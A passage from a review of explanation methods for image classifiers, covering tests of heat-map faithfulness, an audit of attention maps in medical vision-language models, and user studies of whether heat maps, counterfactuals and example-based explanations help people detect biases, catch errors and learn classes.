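| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more cautious about the shortcut network, but no group clearly rejected it without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. People who saw influential training images gave the sound and shortcut networks the same median rating, which also matters for case-based explanations.

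### When the test of a heat map misleads

A heat map can be tested without relying on human judgment by hiding the marked regions and measuring how the prediction changes. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM's values and the resulting changes in the score, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backprop. A perfect match would be 1, so Grad-CAM agreed with the test better than Guided Backprop did, but still only loosely.

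Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that the method used to hide a region can decide the result. They tested heat maps for a classifier of breast MRI scans by removing patches in order, starting with those the heat map marked as most important, and averaging the classifier's confidence over the whole process. A lower average means that the heat map ranked the important patches higher. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the network's attention, the weights that control how much each patch draws on the others. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

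| How patches were hidden | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method appears to do about as badly as a random order. The "black" value was far outside the range of the real scans, so the patches probably disrupted the classifier wherever they were. Attention masking avoids unusual pixel values by leaving the hidden patches out of the network's calculation. With masking, Grad-CAM does far better than a random order.

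Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of explanation methods depends strongly on how patches are hidden. Their table supports a milder claim, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods in every row, and the differences between them were too small to matter. The way of hiding patches mostly changed whether either method seemed worth using. The study also tested only one classifier, which was right on only 57% of the test scans.

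Better masking is thus a genuine reply to some of the criticism of heat maps, because a poor test can make a useful method look worthless. It doesn't rescue every kind of heat map, as an audit from July 2026 found. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, examined medical vision-language models, which take an X-ray and a written question and produce a written answer. Developers often explain the answers with maps of the model's attention. The audit had three checks:

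- Does the map cover the box that a radiologist drew around the finding better than it covers shifted or random boxes?
- How much of the map falls inside a radiologist's detailed outline?
- Does the map match the regions that affect the answer when the program greys out each patch in turn?

Every vision-language model failed at least one check. For the basic version of Google's MedGemma, attention covered 3.7% of the correct box, compared with 4.2% for shifted boxes and 5.2% for distant random ones. Its attention was also slightly stronger on patches that had less effect when hidden (a correlation of −0.10). Two retrained versions of MedGemma and a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL, also had negative correlations. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but the picture hardly affected its answers, which were the same 99.1% of the time when it received no picture.

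Other kinds of map did no better on MedGemma. Integrated Gradients had correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 with the size of each patch's effect. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture much as LIME does, had correlations of about 0.01. The audit used grey patches, which the breast MRI study gives reason to distrust, but Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and none produced a positive correlation.

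According to the audit, two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers explained with Grad-CAM passed all three checks, but their figures are less impressive than that suggests. For one of them, a DenseNet, 21% of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same as the best vision-language result. The DenseNet's average score was 0.690 when the most important pixels were restored first, compared with 0.666 when pixels were restored in random order. The tables don't include a figure for the correlation between its maps and the effect of hiding patches. The audit is strong evidence against the attention maps it tested, but it doesn't establish that Grad-CAM is faithful.

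The first two checks also assume that the model should use the same parts of the image as a radiologist. If a classifier relied on a hospital tag, a faithful heat map would mark the tag and fail both checks. Agreement with experts shows that a map is plausible, but showing that it is faithful requires a test that changes the image.

### Narrower questions

Heat maps are easier to defend when they address a more specific question than "why did the model predict this?", such as why it chose one class over another. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on Grad-CAM and related methods and describes a shift towards such comparisons. For example, Finer-CAM explains why one class scores higher than a similar one.

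For the meerkat, this would mean mapping the score for "bear" minus the score for "ape". This difference is more relevant to the decision boundary because it is zero there, whereas the "bear" score alone can be high on both sides. The map still doesn't show how far away the boundary is. Eshghi and colleagues add that researchers measure faithfulness, localisation and robustness with different protocols, so it is hard to say which of the newer methods is best.

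Lundberg and Lee directly tested heat maps that compare two classes. They used the heat maps to choose which 20% of the pixels to remove from a handwritten 8 to make a network read it as a 3, and judged each map by how far the network's output shifted towards 3. Over 20 images, methods that estimated Shapley values more accurately produced larger shifts.

A heat map can also help check whether a network relies on a suspected shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues recommend making the map from images that contain the shortcut, for the class linked to it. An inspector who suspects the hospital tag should map the prediction "pre-puberty" on tagged X-rays, since maps of untagged X-rays may look normal. Maps from sound networks also marked the tag, so the inspector then needs to remove it and see whether the prediction changes.

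Sobieski and colleagues' region-constrained counterfactuals similarly combine the two kinds of explanation, using a heat map to select a region and a generator to edit it. But edits to randomly placed regions worked almost as often, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that the heat map marked the right region.

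## Do these explanations help people judge a model?

Removing a hospital tag from an X-ray tests whether a classifier relies on the tag, but someone first has to suspect it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people find out what a classifier relies on, and whether they help with three other tasks that are easy to confuse with this one. With the classifier of apes and bears, the four tasks are finding out whether it relies on the background, deciding whether "bear" is the right label for a particular picture, predicting how it will label the next picture, and learning to tell apes from bears without the classifier.

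People who succeed at one task may not succeed at another. Someone who knows that a classifier labels any dog on snow a wolf can predict its answers even if they cannot recognise a wolf. A student can learn bird species from a classifier's explanations and still not know when the classifier is wrong.

### Finding a model's bias

LIME's explanations drew students' attention to the snow in the wolf and husky experiment, but that study had no comparison group. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports a stricter test, which used artificial pictures of two animals built from blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. The animals differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also linked to the class, while its posture and the background colour were not.

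A program drew the pictures, so the researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure how the network responded. Its prediction changed in 41.7% of cases when they moved the legs, 7.1% when they changed the animal's colour, and 3.9% when they changed the block shape. It changed in 2.6% of cases when they changed the background, but in no consistent direction.

The study recruited 240 people online, all with academic degrees, and assigned each to one of three explanations:

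- The baseline group saw 50 pictures sorted into five columns by the model's output, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The counterfactual group saw rows in which one animal gradually changed as the score moved from one class to the other.
- The concept group saw pictures with highlighted regions, which stood for concepts that a program had found in the network's features.

The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which can reconstruct an image exactly from its features. The method moves the features across the boundary, much as Mirror-CFE does, then runs the network backwards, so it doesn't need a separate decoder.

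Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Attribute | Right answer | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
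| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted pictures was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals were significantly better for leg position and colour and significantly worse for the background, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance.

The colour result counts in favour of counterfactuals. Colour helped to predict the class mainly when the leg position was ambiguous, so the link was hard to see in a grid of pictures. Some people also assumed that a relevant colour had to match the class every time, and most of them missed the bias.

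The background result shows that a small flaw in a counterfactual can mislead people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background shifted by an average of 0.045, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the three relevant attributes. Twenty-one people mentioned the shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

People shown concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. Someone who answered "relevant" every time would have scored 60%. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, so people couldn't tell whether colour, shape or posture was responsible, which is also a weakness of heat maps.

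The comparison may be slightly biased in favor of the counterfactuals. Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written answers suggested that they had seriously misunderstood the task or copied their answers. This removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and nine of the 80 who saw sorted pictures. An inspector could reasonably start with sorted pictures, which need only the model's outputs, and then use counterfactuals to look for anything the pictures don't show.

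### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

To catch an overconfident prediction, a person has to reject it despite the explanation that comes with it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people do this, with 950 participants in 19 studies of 50 each. It compared Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet with BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, and ProtoTree, which compares the picture with prototypes arranged in a decision tree.

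In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants would have to use the explanation. The table shows the share of predictions that participants judged correct.

| Explanation | Pictures | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
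| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants accepted most wrong predictions in every row. If a bird classifier is right on 80 of 100 pictures and people accept its predictions at the Grad-CAM rates, they would accept about 58 correct predictions and 13 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted predictions would be 81%, hardly better than the original 80%. At the ProtoPNet rates, it would be just under 85%. ProtoPNet and the network explained by Grad-CAM make different mistakes, so the gap between them may not be due to the explanations alone.

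In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People using Grad-CAM chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the bird classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four classes the model had predicted. When the model was wrong, people using Grad-CAM identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, but this didn't help them find the correct class. A study that measured only how well people predicted the model's output would have made Grad-CAM look useful for catching errors.

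HIVE had no group without explanations. Kim and colleagues point out that with the class names hidden, such a group would have had no relevant information to use. The results therefore show how little the explanations helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but not whether people are more likely to accept a prediction shown with its class name when an explanation is added.

Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use. Their ratings of how well they understood the method fell slightly after they learned their scores.

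Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, studied a task where people could easily see the right answer. In two experiments with 349 people, participants saw handwritten digits with a network's answers and rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Half also saw the three nearest training digits, chosen by a twin system. The other half saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so both groups saw the same number of pictures.

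The nearest neighbours made wrong answers seem slightly more correct. Their mean rating rose from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. Ratings of right answers did not change significantly. People may have rated wrong answers higher partly because neighbours can make a mistake understandable, as with the 6 that a network took for a 0. Even with the neighbours, people rated the wrong answers as clearly wrong.

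Ford and colleagues also varied the system's error rate, from 3% to 60% in the first experiment and from 4% to 28% in the second. Trust was highest when errors were rarest. In the first experiment, it dropped sharply between 3% and 30% and then levelled off. The explanations led people to judge individual mistakes less harshly but had no significant effect on trust in the system as a whole.

Oddly, people who saw more errors rated them as more correct. The mean rating for an error was 1.23 when 3% of the answers were wrong and 1.99 when 60% were. Each person rated about 30 digits, so people in the 3% group saw roughly one error each, and the difference might depend partly on which digits people saw.

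### When to follow the model

People often combine a model's answers with their own judgement, so they need to accept its correct answers and overrule its wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help with this more than displaying the model's probabilities. Their visual task was a set of RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. This is abstract reasoning rather than image classification.

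In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heat map or a short text written by a language model. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while mean confidence on a five-point scale barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised mean confidence to 3.81 but left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%.

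In the second study, the researchers split 100 students into five groups of 20 and chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Students without AI help got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a heat map, a written explanation or the probabilities did not significantly change accuracy. Students who always copied the AI would have scored 60%, about the same as the best group.

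The group that saw probabilities had the highest average accuracy. It also corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for the group with written explanations. The differences in error correction across the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have risen to 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the student's answer otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the answers of the group that saw probabilities, so the rule still needs to be tested with new people.

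The results were different for 80 students answering verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Written explanations from a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the AI's answer alone and 47.0% for the answer with probabilities. The model had often given very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the probabilities did little to help people spot errors.

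The two tasks used different models and different material, so the study can't show why written explanations helped in only one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which people classified cases with no AI, with AI advice and markings of the important features (as in a heat map), or with AI advice and similar examples. Only the group shown examples did better than the group with no AI, and its gain combines the effects of the advice and the examples. The cases were records of people's incomes and short biographies, with the markings on table entries and words, so the result may not hold for photographs.

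### Predicting what the model will do

People who can predict a model's mistakes know when to check it. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a photograph as being about baseball. Participants judged three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each prediction. In the last two blocks, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, measured by the classifier's features, while the control group saw only the picture.

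| Block | Control group, correct out of 20 | Neighbour group, correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First (no neighbours for either group) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The advantage in the third block was highly significant. But the classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block, so a person who recognised every picture and assumed the classifier always did too would have scored 14. The neighbours brought people up to about the level of this rule, and with groups of this size, the remaining difference of 0.3 could be chance.

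Participants clearly used the neighbours, because they did better than the control group when most of a picture's neighbours matched the classifier's answer and worse when few did. This is a problem for catching confident errors, since the neighbours of a misclassified picture may match either the wrong answer or the right one.

Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at recognising the pictures. Before seeing any, the group correctly judged whether a picture was about baseball 98.9% of the time. With neighbours, their accuracy was 92.4% and then 93.4%, while the control group stayed at about 98%. For one picture, only 56% of the neighbour group gave the right answer, compared with 99% of the control group. A doctor who looks at a classifier's similar cases before forming an opinion could be misled in the same way, although this experiment didn't use medical images.

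Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, studied a different prediction task: judging when a model will be most confident. Their counterfactuals keep the predicted class and change only the confidence. They measured confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the two classes:

confidence score = |2 × probability − 1|

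In one example, the model predicts that a divorced or widowed person earns less than $50,000, with a score of 91.5% (a probability of about 0.96). If the person were married, the model would still predict this, but the score would fall to 43.6% (a probability of about 0.72). This shows which features the model's certainty depends on, which an ordinary counterfactual may not reveal.

The study had 180 participants in six groups of 30. Half worked with data on income and half with data on employees who might leave their jobs. Both datasets were tabular, and the model was a logistic regression. For each question, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. The control groups saw each person's details and the predicted class. The other groups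 also saw counterfactuals, as either a table or a graph.

Counterfactuals improved scores substantially, with effect sizes (measured as rank correlations) of 0.41 for tables and 0.62 for graphs on the income data, and 0.85 for tables and 0.87 for graphs on the employee data. Counterfactuals also increased trust in all four comparisons, with effect sizes between 0.21 and 0.51.

However, the test was easy for people who had the explanation. In the example question, the three people described differ only in marital status, and the graph shows how marital status changes the model's confidence. A logistic regression also responds to each feature in the same direction for everyone, so people can apply what they learn from one case to the next. The control group had no information about confidence and often had good reason to choose "I don't have enough information". The study shows that people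 can understand counterfactuals of confidence, but not that they could do so with photographs. It also doesn't show that they could tell when the model's confidence was unjustified, and higher trust isn't a benefit if the model is overconfident.

### Learning the classes

Teaching experiments test whether a classifier's explanations can help people recognise the classes on their own. Goyal and colleagues ran one with 26 graduate students in machine learning, using their region-swapping method. In each session, a student learned two bird species from nine training pictures and then classified five new pictures from memory. During training, all students saw an example of each species. After a mistake, one group saw the regions that distinguished the two birds, another saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third learned only that the answer was wrong.

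Average test accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactuals, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% without an explanation. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, below the usual 95%, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%. Another study, with nine people who knew no machine learning, had a similar result, 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without. Both studies suggest a benefit, but neither was large enough to establish it.

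Learners might also pick up the difference from the rest of the picture and ignore the marked regions. *SCOUT* (2020) addressed this by showing people only the regions that its counterfactual method had selected. It also used two species that people couldn't distinguish by colour alone.

*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) used a similar design on a larger scale, with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species. Its method adds a rule that the swapped regions should show the same part of the bird, so a beak replaces a beak and not a wing. Participants studied ten pairs of pictures with everything outside the selected regions blurred, then classified ten test pictures.

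With randomly chosen training pictures, test accuracy was 80.5% for the new method, 77.4% for SCOUT and 76.7% for the method of Goyal and colleagues. When Vandenhende and colleagues instead chose pictures on which their method was much better at matching the same parts, the figures were 82.1%, 62.8% and 64.3%. The larger gap supports the idea that mismatched parts confuse learners, but it is partly a result of choosing pictures on which the older methods did badly. The random pictures give a fairer estimate of the improvement, about three to four percentage points. The study had no group that received no explanation, so it can't show how much any of the methods helped.

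Region swapping marks differences between two photographs of different birds. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) instead use a diffusion model to turn an example of one class into the other while keeping its identity. For example, they turn a monarch butterfly into the very similar viceroy. They designed the method for categories whose differences even experts find hard to put into words, and applied it in six domains, including retinal images and simulated black holes.

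According to an AI-written review of the paper, reproduced in *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of such reviews, the counterfactuals significantly improved people's ability to tell similar classes apart in user studies.

Such an improvement may come simply from contrast. When a monarch is turned into a viceroy, the pose, lighting and background stay almost the same, so the difference between the species stands out. Ordinary photographs of the two species also differ in pose, lighting and background. A fair control group would see real photographs matched as closely as possible for pose and background. If the counterfactuals still helped more, the benefit would have to come from something other than the pairing.

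Another way to teach people with a model is to have it select and enhance the pictures they learn from, as in *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2025).

The fact that a method teaches people to tell categories apart is weak evidence about how a particular classifier does so, whichever method it is. DIFFusion, for example, aims to reveal differences between categories, and those differences would help a learner just as much if a classifier ignored them and relied on a watermark.

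### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested whether language models could replace the participants. They adapted five published experiments for 14 models and checked whether each model ranked the explanations as people had. One was Chen's experiment on examples and marked features. Another taught people to predict whether a drinker was over the legal limit, and they got 63.6% of the test questions right after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after neither.

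Kenny and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.65 over all models and experiments. It averaged 0.71 in the teaching experiment, where eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, and 0.67 in the income version of Chen's experiment, where four did.

These correlations are limited evidence because both experiments had only three conditions to rank. Three conditions have six possible orders. One gives a correlation of 1 and two give 0.5, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would get a positive correlation half the time. Eight exact matches are still well above the two or three that random ranking would produce on average, but the 14 models learned from similar text and may share tendencies, so they aren't 14 independent tests.

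The test also provides little evidence about explanations of image classifiers. None of the five experiments involved people judging a classifier of photographs, and the language models received the marked features as text with numbers. Researchers can't learn from a language model's answers whether people would notice a slight change in the background, which misled some participants in the Peeky and Stretchy study. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to narrow the candidates before testing them on people.

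### Why the results conflict

Some studies disagree because they test different tasks, but studies of the same task can also disagree because they use different comparisons. An explanation may help people do better than random guessing but no better than they would with the model's outputs alone.

| Study | What the explanation had to beat | What an advantage would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | Pictures sorted by the model's output | It adds something to the outputs |
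| Kim and colleagues | Random guessing | People can get some information from it |
| Ford and colleagues | Unrelated labelled digits | Relevant cases affect people's ratings |
| Glasgow and colleagues | The picture alone | Neighbours help people predict the model |
| Le and colleagues | Case details and the predicted class | People can learn about confidence from it |
| Goyal and colleagues | Example pictures, or Grad-CAM | Marking the differences improves learning |
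| Vandenhende and colleagues | Other counterfactual methods | One method teaches better than another |
| Cohen and colleagues | The AI's answer alone | It improves decisions beyond the answer itself |

Counterfactuals had large effects in the study by Le and colleagues, whose control groups knew nothing about the model's confidence. They had little overall advantage in the study by Sixt and colleagues, where the comparison group could see how certain the model was about 50 pictures. Both results can be true because people learn something about a model from counterfactuals, but can often learn much of it by looking at the model's outputs.

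The studies also measure different things. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment on hidden shortcuts, people rated whether they would recommend a model for use. When Sixt and colleagues asked a similar question in pilot studies, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A favourable rating therefore doesn't prove that the explanation failed to reveal the bias. The ophthalmologists who examined retinal counterfactuals judged whether the images looked real and which class they showed, not whether the classifier's predictions were right.

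How much an explanation influences people also depends on what they already know. Anyone can see that a 6 is not a 0, so a misleading explanation had only a small effect on ratings of the digits. Most people can't identify 200 bird species, and the participants in HIVE didn't see the species' names, so they had little except the explanation to rely on. Doctors reading scans are somewhere between these extremes, so it is hard to apply either result to them directly.

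Finally, many of the groups were too small to settle the question. Le and colleagues calculated that they needed 26 to 29 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, about 0.7 standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues had 20 per group. If displaying probabilities really raised the share of corrected errors from 16% to 37%, the improvement would matter a great deal to a hospital, but a study of that size could easily fail to confirm it.
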